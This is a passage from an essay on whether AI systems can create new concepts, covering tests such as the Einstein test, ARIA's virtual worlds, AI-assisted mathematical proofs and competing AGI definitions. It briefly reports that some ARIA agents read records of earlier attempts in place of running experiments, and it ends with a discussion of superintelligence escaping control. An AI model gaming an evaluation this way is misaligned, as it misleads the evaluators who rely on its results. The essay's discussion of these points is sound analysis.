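Every function in DreamCoder's library is an abbreviation for a combination of the original commands, so Fodor could say that the program has learned nothing it couldn't already express. But it can now solve problems it couldn't solve before, which was Cao and Yang's test for a useful concept. It found the new concepts by looking for patterns in its own solutions, so pattern inference is enough to produce new concepts, at least ones of this size.

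DreamCoder can extract a concept only after solving some tasks without that concept. It could build a function for finding the largest item because it had already learned the parts from easier tasks. If it can't solve any of the tasks with its existing library, it has no solutions to compare and nothing to store. This may make concepts like entropy harder to reach, though Clausius also had earlier results about engines to work from.

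People also choose DreamCoder's starting commands, its tasks and the examples used to check its solutions. Later programs such as Stitch can extract shared functions from much larger collections of code, but Cao and Yang point out that these programs also depend on formal languages, a fixed range of tasks and a standard that people supply. They add that language models are usually trained to predict the next word, which doesn't directly reward inventing a concept and keeping it for later.

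No known principle prevents engineers from removing these restrictions. They could give a language model a permanent library for its own concepts and reward it when a stored concept helps with later problems. Choosing the problems is harder. DreamCoder creates practice tasks at random, but it uses them only to train its neural network and cannot tell whether any of them is worth solving for its own sake.

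## What AI systems have shown on tests of frame change

No known principle stops a machine from creating concepts, so only experiments can show to what extent current systems can do it. In most of the tests, people supply part of the new frame in advance, such as the anomaly to explain or the form of the answer, so a success is evidence only about the part the system had to find itself.

### The Einstein test

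In the *Einstein test*, an AI with knowledge only up to some date tries to reach a later scientific breakthrough by itself. Under a proposal from May 2026, the developers first submit the design of their system. A committee of experts then picks a breakthrough, such as special relativity, and collects everything scientists knew before it. The system trains on this collection, and the testers describe the problems scientists faced at the time. The system can then ask for experimental data, and experts supply any that researchers of the period had or could have gathered. If the system needs data those researchers couldn't have gathered, it can design its own experiment, and the experts arrange for it to be carried out. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it.

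It is hard to describe the problem without giving away part of the answer. The proposers warn testers about this, but one of their own examples is asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody measured this effect until 1938, so few physicists in 1904 would have thought there was anything to explain. Einstein derived it from his new account of time, so a system asked to explain it has already received a large hint.

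A system could also meet the test's requirement of formal equivalence while keeping the old picture of time. In 1904, the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz published equations for converting one observer's measurements of distance and time into another's. After some corrections that Henri Poincaré made in 1905, they are the same as Einstein's. But Lorentz still believed in a single true time, and in the ether, a medium that physicists thought light waves travelled through. Most physicists would say that a system that only corrected Lorentz's equations had missed Einstein's main idea.

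The cutoff date of the training text matters too. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) mentions a version of the test from Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind. Hassabis asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. But by the end of 1911, Einstein had published the equivalence principle and used it to predict that gravity bends light.

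| Text ends in | Already in print | Left to discover |
|---|---|---|
| 1904 | Lorentz's equations, and several failed attempts to detect the ether | Special relativity, in which time depends on the observer |
| 1906 | Special relativity | The equivalence principle, curved spacetime and the equations of gravity |
| 1911 | The equivalence principle | Curved spacetime and the equations of gravity |
| 1914 | Einstein and Grossmann's theory of curved spacetime | The correct equations |

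Zahavy thinks language models can't make the jump to the equivalence principle. Text up to 1911 already includes the principle, so a success with that text would be compatible with his view. To test his view, the text would have to stop by 1906.

Even if the training data has the right cutoff date, a success could be misleading. Suppose a model writes a thousand theories and the testers recognise the correct one. This would show that the model can generate the theory, but not that it can tell it from the other 999. A failure would be weak evidence of a lack of intelligence, because nearly every physicist in 1905 also failed to find the theory.

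Nobody has run the full test, but its proposers point to a smaller case as a proof of concept. In 2025, Google's AI co-scientist suggested how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had reached the same explanation in experiments they hadn't yet published. The system could not have taken the answer from a published paper, but much of the groundwork was in a 2023 paper it had access to. In that paper, the same group reported that these pieces of DNA travel by taking tails from viruses. The system had to add that the tails can come from viruses that infect other species. This hypothesis is useful, and biologists had missed it for some time, but it uses only concepts already in the 2023 paper.

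### Models trained on old text

The Einstein test requires a model trained without any text about the breakthrough. Developers can't reliably remove that knowledge from a modern model, so they have to train a new one on text from before the breakthrough. For a project called Machina Mirabilis, Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a language model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from before 1900.

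Hla then trained the model on contradictions, according to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the description of one version. Hla gave the model evidence such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal only if its frequency is high enough, however bright it is. The model had to work out why nineteenth-century physics couldn't account for this, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) strengthened its better answers. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later version scored higher. The score is hard to interpret without knowing how a physicist of 1900 would have done.

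The practice gave the model a lot of help. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results, including the slow turning of Mercury's orbit and the particular colours that hot gases emit, and nobody told them which ones would need a new theory. Hla chose a few that did and prompted the model to explain why the old physics failed. The model therefore didn't have to judge which results were relevant, which was Semmelweis's main achievement in the Vienna maternity clinics. It still had to suggest what might replace the old physics, so a good answer would be some evidence of abduction.

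Later knowledge also gets into the training text. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the standard model's data includes some post-1900 material, so Hla trained a separate line of models on stricter selections. In *GPT-1905*, Hla describes another model, which was trained on text up to 1905. It can draw on Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of electrons, but not on special relativity or the photon.

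Talkie, from Levine and colleagues, is much larger, with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 and built a filter to remove anything more recent. Talkie can still state that Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933 and give a few facts about the Second World War and the United Nations. Such facts can come from books with the wrong date in the catalogue, or from old books with a modern introduction. In a test of scientific discovery, one modern footnote about the subject being tested could spoil the result.

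Old text is also hard for machines to read. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary computer transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on transcriptions by people. Simple corrections raised this to 70%. Newer transcription software is more accurate, but it sometimes adds modern facts. Modern influence can also enter after the main training. To teach Talkie to follow instructions, its makers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its answers, and an earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles after this training.

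The makers suggest testing whether such a model could arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. So far they have tried an easier test, in which they showed models with no knowledge of digital computers a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. With a hundred attempts at each problem, the models solved some, but every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. Talkie's best success was to decode a cipher. Given a program that shifted each letter five places forwards, it changed a plus to a minus to shift them back. This is good pattern inference, since the model had to see that decoding reverses encoding, but all the concepts it needed were already in the examples.

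Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025, was trained on 36 trillion. The original ChatGPT couldn't do new research in physics even though its training data included text about relativity, so it would not be surprising if an equally capable model failed to invent relativity. Einstein developed the theory after reading far less text than any of these models were trained on. A person who read for eight hours a day for 20 years would get through about a billion words, while GPT-1900 was trained on more than ten times as much. A failure by a model trained on old text may therefore reflect how inefficiently current models learn rather than a specific inability to change the frame.

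### Giving up the obvious answer

Shi and colleagues avoid historical text by making up small mathematical puzzles. In a simplified version of the easiest one, a process has a start, a hidden middle stage and an end, and the solver has to say what states the middle stage contains. Without more information, the natural answer is a single state that connects the start to the end. The testers then add an operation that rearranges the middle states. It never moves the state that the start leads to, but it moves at least one other state, and applying it twice returns every state to its original place. The middle stage can have at most three states.

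A single state no longer works because the operation would have nothing to move. Any state that moves must swap places with another, and neither can be the state that the start leads to. The middle stage must therefore have exactly three states, and the solver has to invent two of them.

The researchers first tested the models without the extra conditions to check that the natural answer was their default. GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it in 106 of 108 trials. With the conditions, they gave the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials. They also passed all 54 control trials, in which different conditions made the default correct, so they hadn't just learned to reject obvious answers.

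Across all 14 models, only one of 13,300 answers returned to the default after the conditions had excluded it. But many of the other answers were also wrong. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which answer without reasoning first, broke a rule in 2,385 of 2,416 answers. Other models often reached the token limit before finishing. When the researchers raised the limit from 12,000 to 18,000 tokens for four of them, correct answers rose from 177 to 353 out of 432.

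The test involves at most a mild form of restructuring. In the nine-dot problem, people follow an unstated rule and have to notice it before they can drop it. In these puzzles, the instructions rule out the default and specify what an answer looks like. Shi and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also point out that a long puzzle isn't necessarily a hard one. On the largest puzzles, a random guess would be right about once in 1.6 billion attempts, but anyone who understands the structure can write down the answer directly.

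A failure would have been more informative, because strong models giving the default answer despite the conditions would have been good evidence that they can't leave familiar patterns even with help. The results make that claim hard to defend, but they don't show that a model would have thought of the conditions itself.

*LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) tested whether models could identify rule changes without being told what had changed. The researchers gave models a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a tiny language for defining functions), and a second version in which some rules might be different. The models often noticed that something had changed but struggled to work out which rules. When several changes interacted, they frequently found only some of them. Extra reasoning seemed to help only modestly, though the researchers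 consider this result preliminary.

Noticing that a frame has failed and finding a better one therefore seem to be separate skills, at least in these models. Similarly, in the nine-dot experiments, half of the people who drew lines outside the square without a hint still failed. But the changed rules in the models' test have the same form as the old ones, so a model can succeed without a new concept.

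### Worlds with unfamiliar laws

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, built a test in which an AI system has to run experiments to find out which rules apply, as scientists usually do. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five virtual worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world has about five hidden rules, and things behave very differently there than on Earth. The AI system, called Albert, gets three to six instruments and up to 24 hours to find the rules. Within Albert, a language model plays several roles in turn. It makes initial observations, proposes hypotheses with experiments to test them, chooses one, runs the experiment and starts again with the results.

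With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world and all but one in the world of cause and effect. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every rule in the world of cause and effect but only two in the chemistry world. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics, and each of those worlds had rules that no model found. Both models date from the first half of 2026, and scores had risen considerably over the previous six months.

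ARIA scores models generously. It runs each model three times in each world and counts only the best run, so a model with a 30% chance of a good run has about a 66% chance of getting at least one. It also doesn't penalize wrong rules, so a model that submits five correct rules and ten false ones scores as well as a model that submits only the correct five. A scientist given all fifteen would still have to find out which five were correct, and that is most of the work.

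Some early runs were worthless because the agents could see records of previous attempts and sometimes read those instead of doing experiments. ARIA now keeps the runs apart, and it keeps the rules secret so that they don't end up in the training data of future models.

Albert can't succeed by remembering textbooks, and it has to give up strong expectations about how chemicals or animals behave. That is real evidence of restructuring, and choosing experiments takes some judgement about what is relevant. The evidence for concept creation is weaker. The instruments determine what Albert can measure, and if every rule relates quantities the instruments already measure, Albert never needs a new quantity. Outsiders can't check whether the rules are like this, because they are secret. ARIA mentions the common criticism that language models can't invent new categories, but isn't sure it is right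 and has asked other researchers for experiments that could settle the question.

### Looking for concepts inside a model

A model might use a concept without stating it, so some researchers look for concepts in what a model has learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the paths of planets in millions of simulated solar systems until it could predict very accurately where each planet would go next. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions.

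Under Newton's law of gravity, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formula that matched the model's answers was a combination of terms, including sines, with no physical meaning. When the researchers repeated the search on different groups of solar systems, they got different formulas. The model could predict orbits without having anything like Newton's concept of gravity.

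Vafa and colleagues' result is one of the clearest demonstrations that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good concept. But Kepler's laws also describe planetary orbits very well without mentioning force. Newton's law was a great advance because it also covered tides and falling apples. The model was trained only on orbits, so a more general law would have done little to improve its predictions. It was also small, with about 100 million parameters. If a large model were trained on orbits, tides and falling objects together and still used a separate rule for each, that would be much stronger evidence that prediction alone doesn't lead to concepts like Newton's.

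Chess provides evidence on the other side. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in its internal activity that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept only patterns that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

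Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these patterns. Next, they studied AlphaZero's choices and tried a new set of positions. All four did better on the new set. The study had no comparison group, so practice with unusual positions may account for some of the improvement. Still, the patterns appear to be concepts in a fairly strong sense, because people could learn them from examples and use them in new positions, and human chess players had largely overlooked them.

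AlphaZero found these concepts in a game with fixed rules and a fixed goal, so it is evidence that a machine can create concepts when somebody else has set the standard of success. The concepts also helped AlphaZero win, while a general law of force would hardly have improved the orbit model's predictions. This may explain the different results, but the two systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

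### New theorems and old concepts

AI's most impressive achievements so far have been in mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) noted that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved by then required a counterexample rather than a proof.

One of the ten concerns coloured networks. Suppose we join every pair of people in a group with a line and give each line one of *k* colours. If the group is large enough, some three people must be joined by three lines of the same colour. With two colours this always happens in a group of six, and with three colours in a group of 17. OpenAI's system proved that, as the number of colours grows, the required size grows faster than any exponential. The proof requires showing that the lines in some very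 large groups can be coloured without creating a triangle of a single colour. The kind of object that would settle the problem is clear from the start, and Gangloff expected current systems to do well on tasks like this.

Gowers warns that the category of counterexamples is hard to define. In 1937, Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number beyond a certain point is the sum of three primes. Logically, he had to find an example of such a point, but the hard part was proving something about all the numbers beyond it, so nobody would call this a search for an example. Gowers also expected his observations to go out of date quickly, and within four months AI had helped to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics.

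A solution can contain a new idea without a new concept. The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* describes a problem that Gowers gave to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, about the possible sizes of certain sets of sums. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had proved an exponential bound. The model replaced it with a polynomial one by fitting some algebraic structures into a far smaller range of numbers while keeping the properties that mattered. Rajagopal thought the key idea was completely original but the methods were similar to those in his own proof, which makes the result exploration of a high standard in Boden's terms.

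### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann found that the distribution of the prime numbers depends on where a function called the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. If they do, a simple estimate of how many primes lie below a large number has an error with only about half as many digits as the number.

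On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof by one of its models of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that allows the zeros to lie off the critical line, but only within a limited distance. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the full hypothesis. Their proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent Lean experts confirmed the next day that it is correct.

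The two proofs may differ in how much is new. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof of the weaker statement uses many ideas that people had toyed with but never managed to put together. The proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to him at first glance.

thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a blog post, quotes Alpöge's own account of where the ideas came from. The proof descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 about a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov wanted to limit the number of points on a curve. He constructed a function that is zero at each of these points many times over, in the way that (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2. Suppose such a function can have at most 1,000 zeros, counted like this.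 If it has ten at every point, there can be at most 100 points.

Mathematicians differentiate a function to find out how many times over it is zero at a point. Whole numbers can't be differentiated in any ordinary sense, so Stepanov's argument doesn't carry over directly to the primes. Alpöge could combine two quite different ideas, one of them itself new, in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided the work towards a similar situation in the real one. This led him and Claude to theta lifts, an existing tool for turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. In the proof, a long chain of theta lifts replaces repeated zeros. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, so a sum up to a million needs a chain of about 1,000. Alpöge says that dozens of such contributions followed and Claude far outpaced him near the end.

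Most of the ingredients, including Stepanov's argument and theta lifts, are decades old. But the chain gives mathematicians a substitute for repeated zeros, which they previously lacked, and that could well count as a new concept. In Cao and Yang's definition, a concept must be useful enough across a family of tasks to justify adding it, and must make some of those tasks possible for the first time. The same method proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers many functions related to the zeta function, and Alpöge expects it to go further. That is some evidence that the idea is reusable. The evidence that Claude created the concept alone is weaker, because Alpöge chose the approach and the first new idea came before Claude's long run of contributions.

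Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes a March 2026 interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao said he expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. From Alpöge's description, the proof fits the second possibility better. But a surprising connection can lead to a new type of mathematics after a few years of study, so it is too early to rule out the first.

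Nobody can yet judge the proof as a whole. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, Alpöge conceded that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was excited by the result but noted to the press that no human fully understands it. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the axioms, but it can't identify which of the 17 million lines contain an idea worth keeping.

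### What counts as a success in mathematics

Among human mathematicians, solving a famous problem has been a reliable sign of new ideas. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argue that AI may break this connection. They think that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that companies that use famous problems as benchmarks may harm the field. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

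IQ scores are weaker evidence about a machine than about a person, and the same may be true of new theorems. A machine that combines existing concepts on an enormous scale may be able to prove a theorem that people could have reached only by inventing new ones. A 166-page proof that OpenAI published in September 2026 illustrates the difficulty. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of liquids and gases, and shows that under suitable outside forces the speed of a flow can become infinite in a finite time. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* points out that the paper contains little of the explanation that mathematicians usually give.

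Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had announced a related result with Alpöge the day before. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, notes that Buckmaster gave considerable credit to ideas from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Guillen thinks this supports the view that language models draw on what a community has already created. He suggests that mathematicians should take pride in a good new idea from a model, since it grew out of their work. But human mathematicians also depend on earlier ideas, so tracing the ideas behind a proof doesn't show that nothing in it is new.

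People can also gain new concepts without solving the problem. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) remembers trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote down the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, took the differences between neighbours (7, 19, 37, 61), and then took the differences again (12, 18, 24). A third round gives 6 every time. He found that any power eventually gives a constant row in this way, with 24s for fourth powers and 120s for fifth powers. He made no progress on the theorem, so a test that recorded only whether he proved it would have given him zero, but he had discovered for himself a technique that he later met in his studies.

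Gowers agrees with much of the declaration but declined to sign it, partly because it treats understanding as the primary goal. He thinks some mathematicians want to understand things and value problems as a way to do so, while others, including him, mainly want to solve problems and value concepts because they help. For the second group, a proof from familiar ideas is a complete success.

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees more strongly. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that the standard of mathematical understanding has changed before. Mathematicians came to accept computer proofs, and proofs thousands of pages long that no one person can fully absorb. They also routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't studied. This is a good argument for accepting AI proofs as mathematics, but it doesn't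 address whether the systems that find them create concepts.

M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees in the same article that understanding matters most, but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing results. He also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems yet keep some fundamental weakness. Whether it has such a weakness should become clearer as mathematicians study the Riemann proof. If they or other AI systems can extract the chain of theta lifts and use it on problems unrelated to the zeta function, it will be hard to deny that the proof introduced a new concept.

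## How the definition decides what AI claims mean

Most arguments about whether machines are intelligent have the same form: intelligence is X, machines can (or can't) do X, so machines can (or can't) match us. The conclusion follows if "match us" means only "match us at X". But most people take it to mean matching everything human minds can do, and that conclusion needs another premise connecting X to our other abilities.

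Suppose a company releases a system called Corvid. It scores higher than 99% of people on unpublished matrix puzzles. It has also proved six open mathematical conjectures, and a proof checker has confirmed every step. All six proofs combine existing techniques, and Corvid has never introduced a concept that anyone went on to use.

| Definition of intelligence | Is Corvid intelligent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
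| Boring: what IQ tests measure | Yes, more so than 99% of people | The matrix score settles it |
| Minsky: the ability to solve hard problems | Yes | The conjectures had defeated human experts |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: the abilities of a well-educated adult | Can't tell | Matrices and mathematics are worth at most 14% of the total |
| Legg and Hutter: success across all computable environments | Can't tell | Two kinds of task are a tiny sample |
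| Chollet: efficiency at learning new skills | Can't tell | It depends on how much Corvid practised on similar problems |
| The ability to restructure a problem | Perhaps | Corvid may have had to drop an assumption to find a proof, but a finished proof wouldn't show this |
| The ability to create concepts | Not on this evidence | Nobody has found a new concept in its work |

People who hold different definitions would also react differently to new facts about Corvid. If Corvid turned out to have practised on a million matrix puzzles, Chollet would think less of its score, but the answer under Boring's definition would stay the same. If mathematicians extracted a reusable concept from one of the proofs, the answer would change under the definition that requires changing the conceptual frame. A mathematician stuck on a conjecture has good reason to try Corvid under any of these definitions.

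### IQ scores and "pattern matching"

The claim "This model has an IQ of 136" relies on Boring's definition. It is true if the model answered as many puzzles correctly as a person with that IQ would. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes a "deflationary" way of talking about g, which treats it as only a shorthand for the correlations between tests. A machine's IQ makes sense as a similar shorthand for its result on one test. But few people interpret it that way, even though a machine's score is much weaker evidence than a person's of what else it can do.

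People who say that AI "only matches patterns" usually want to show that it can't do much. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects examples from left-wing writers and magazines. Cory Doctorow calls AI a word-guessing program, and *The Nation* compares what AI knows with what a calculator knows about addition. According to Transformer, many on the left think such descriptions settle what AI can do, now and in the future.

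If the claim is about training, it is roughly true of the longest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text, but not of the later stages, in which developers reward it for good answers. The claim could also mean that these models have no real concepts, and the experiments on planetary orbits and AlphaZero's chess give mixed evidence about that. Or it could be a definition, under which matching patterns doesn't count as intelligence.

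None of these readings implies a limit on what a machine can do. Anyone claiming a limit has to argue, for each task, that the task needs more than pattern inference. That may be true of inventing the concept of entropy, but it is false of solving matrix puzzles.

In *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*, the journalist Jesse Singal describes a public exchange with another writer, Osita Nwanevu. Nwanevu had written that whether language models can "actually think" matters to how many jobs they can replace. Singal asked which definition of thinking Nwanevu meant. Nwanevu had none in particular, but said that asking whether a model can think is also a way of asking whether it can be a doctor or only a tool for doctors. Singal thinks a model's economic impact depends on how competently it does the work, whatever happens inside it.

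Nwanevu is right that a system's inner workings could matter in unusual cases. A doctor sometimes has to notice that a patient fits none of the usual diagnoses, and a system that always picks the nearest match would be dangerous. But a hospital can check for this by testing the system on unusual patients, without first deciding what thinking is.

### Three forecasts that sound alike

In October 2026, Demis Hassabis said AGI was two to three years away, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). In September, Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind and co-author of the universal intelligence formula, was still comfortable estimating a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 (CNA, *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines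 Update* (2026) that an AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027.

These forecasts are about different things. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes Legg's scale, which has several levels, and the AI Futures Project has its own milestones.

| Milestone | What would count | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (Hassabis) | One system with every human cognitive ability, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity | 2028 or 2029 |
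| Minimal AGI (Legg) | An agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 50% by 2028 |
| Full AGI (Legg) | The whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures Project) | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (AI Futures Project) | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

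Hassabis's definition requires the strongest kind of frame change. In a January 2025 interview with Kantrowitz (2025), he pointed out that machines could play Go at world-champion level and asked whether one could have invented the game. A year later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving one. By his definition, then, even proving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't be enough. He also wanted AGI to create new genres of art and to control a body as well as athletes do. No person can do all of this, so a machine could outperform every individual human at most things and still not be an AGI in his sense.

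Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes the Davos remarks at length. He shares this definition but thinks AGI won't arrive this decade, so he and Hassabis disagree about the facts. But Marcus also co-authored the test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, on which a system could score 100% without inventing anything. AGI could therefore arrive by one definition he has endorsed while still being far off by another.

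Hassabis's AGI is close to Legg's full AGI, but their forecasts for that milestone have diverged. In December 2025, Legg expected minimal AGI in about two years and full AGI three to six years after that, between 2030 and 2034. Hassabis's forecast at the time was five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), so the two overlapped. Hassabis's October forecast is much bolder than Legg's, although a headline could sum up both as "AGI by 2028".

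To count as a minimal AGI, a system has to pass tests of typical human tasks, and then teams of people spend months looking for weak points, with access to every detail of the system. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg told Patel that if people make an effort and still can't find a task on which the machine does worse than people, it is an AGI for all practical purposes. Corvid could fail this test because it can't follow a film. A system that passed might never make a scientific discovery, since most people never do.

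The AI Futures Project defines its milestones mainly by what an employer would choose. For example, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI that the leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A company might prefer AI researchers to human ones because they can run a million experiments, even if none of them has better ideas than a good human scientist. So the definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher doesn't require the ability to change the conceptual frame.

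Whether AI research requires changing the conceptual frame still affects the forecast. Lifland and colleagues' models include "research taste", roughly the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that many people see research taste as the main reason AI companies still need human researchers. A very fast machine with mediocre taste may be good enough if progress comes mostly from trying variations on known methods, but it will get stuck if progress requires new concepts, and the forecast will then probably be too early.

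Even if the forecast is right, the AI researchers might not be able to do physics or medicine. A system could also beat experts at "virtually all tasks" without ever inventing a concept like entropy, because experts rarely need to do that in their work. Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

### Large effects without a new frame

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what the technology can do. In one of their examples, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. This view doesn't rely on any definition of intelligence, because it would be true if hospitals, courts and companies were slow to use each new ability, and that could happen even if machines surpassed us by every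 definition.

So it would be a mistake to cite Kapoor and colleagues as evidence that AI isn't intelligent or that its effects will be small. Narayanan and Kapoor called AI a "normal" technology in *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, but they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

They separately claim that there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. As evidence, they report that expert reviewers rejected research papers by leading AI agents. The rejections don't show that AI can't change the frame, because writing a solid paper about a known method is open-ended and takes a lot of judgement but needn't involve any new concept.

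Both the AI Futures Project and Kapoor and colleagues could be right about 2027, because an AI company might replace its researchers while drug trials continued at their usual speed. The real dispute is whether a superintelligent AI would then remove such obstacles, as many AI executives expect and Kapoor and colleagues doubt.

Someone can also take a very strict view of frame change and still expect AI to have large effects. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, calls language models "stochastic interpolation machines" that recombine what they have learned, and objects that special relativity required people to abandon the available concepts. But Jeannot expects AI to be very valuable to science within existing frameworks. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, took a few hours and about thirty attempts to solve a combinatorics problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had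 spent several weeks on. Jeannot worries that AI will produce so many results of this kind that real changes of framework become rarer.

Most paid work doesn't call for new concepts either. An accountant who prepares tax returns may occasionally have to restructure a problem, but nobody expects the accountant to invent a new concept of tax. A machine that did this work well and cheaply could put many accountants out of work without creating any concepts.

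A machine can also be dangerous without having new ideas. In 2017, a program called WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals, and demanded money to unlock them. It spread through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. WannaCry wasn't intelligent by any reasonable definition. A machine that was very good at finding and using familiar kinds of flaws could do far more damage.

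### Does the case for existential risk use two definitions?

Müller and Cannon think that the standard argument for existential risk from AI, the risk that it will lead to human extinction, changes its definition of intelligence halfway. They state the argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
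3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the second premise the *orthogonality thesis*. His best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it were intelligent enough, it might turn the whole world, including us, into paperclips.

An argument doesn't work if a word changes meaning partway through. Feathers are light and nothing light is dark, but this doesn't show that no feathers are dark, because "light" refers first to weight and then to color. Müller and Cannon think "intelligence" changes meaning in a similar way. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so the premise about control concerns *general intelligence*, the kind humans have, but to a greater degree. The orthogonality thesis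 concerns *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises on these readings, but then the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one meaning of intelligence throughout. If it means general intelligence, they find the orthogonality thesis hard to believe. People can think about their goals and change them, so a machine that far exceeded us in every domain should be able to do so too. If it means instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the machine would get out of control. AlphaZero is superhuman at chess and harmless, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, the machine would have to reason about more than its task, like the imagined Go program that considers its off switch, and they doubt that it could do so without also questioning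 its goal.

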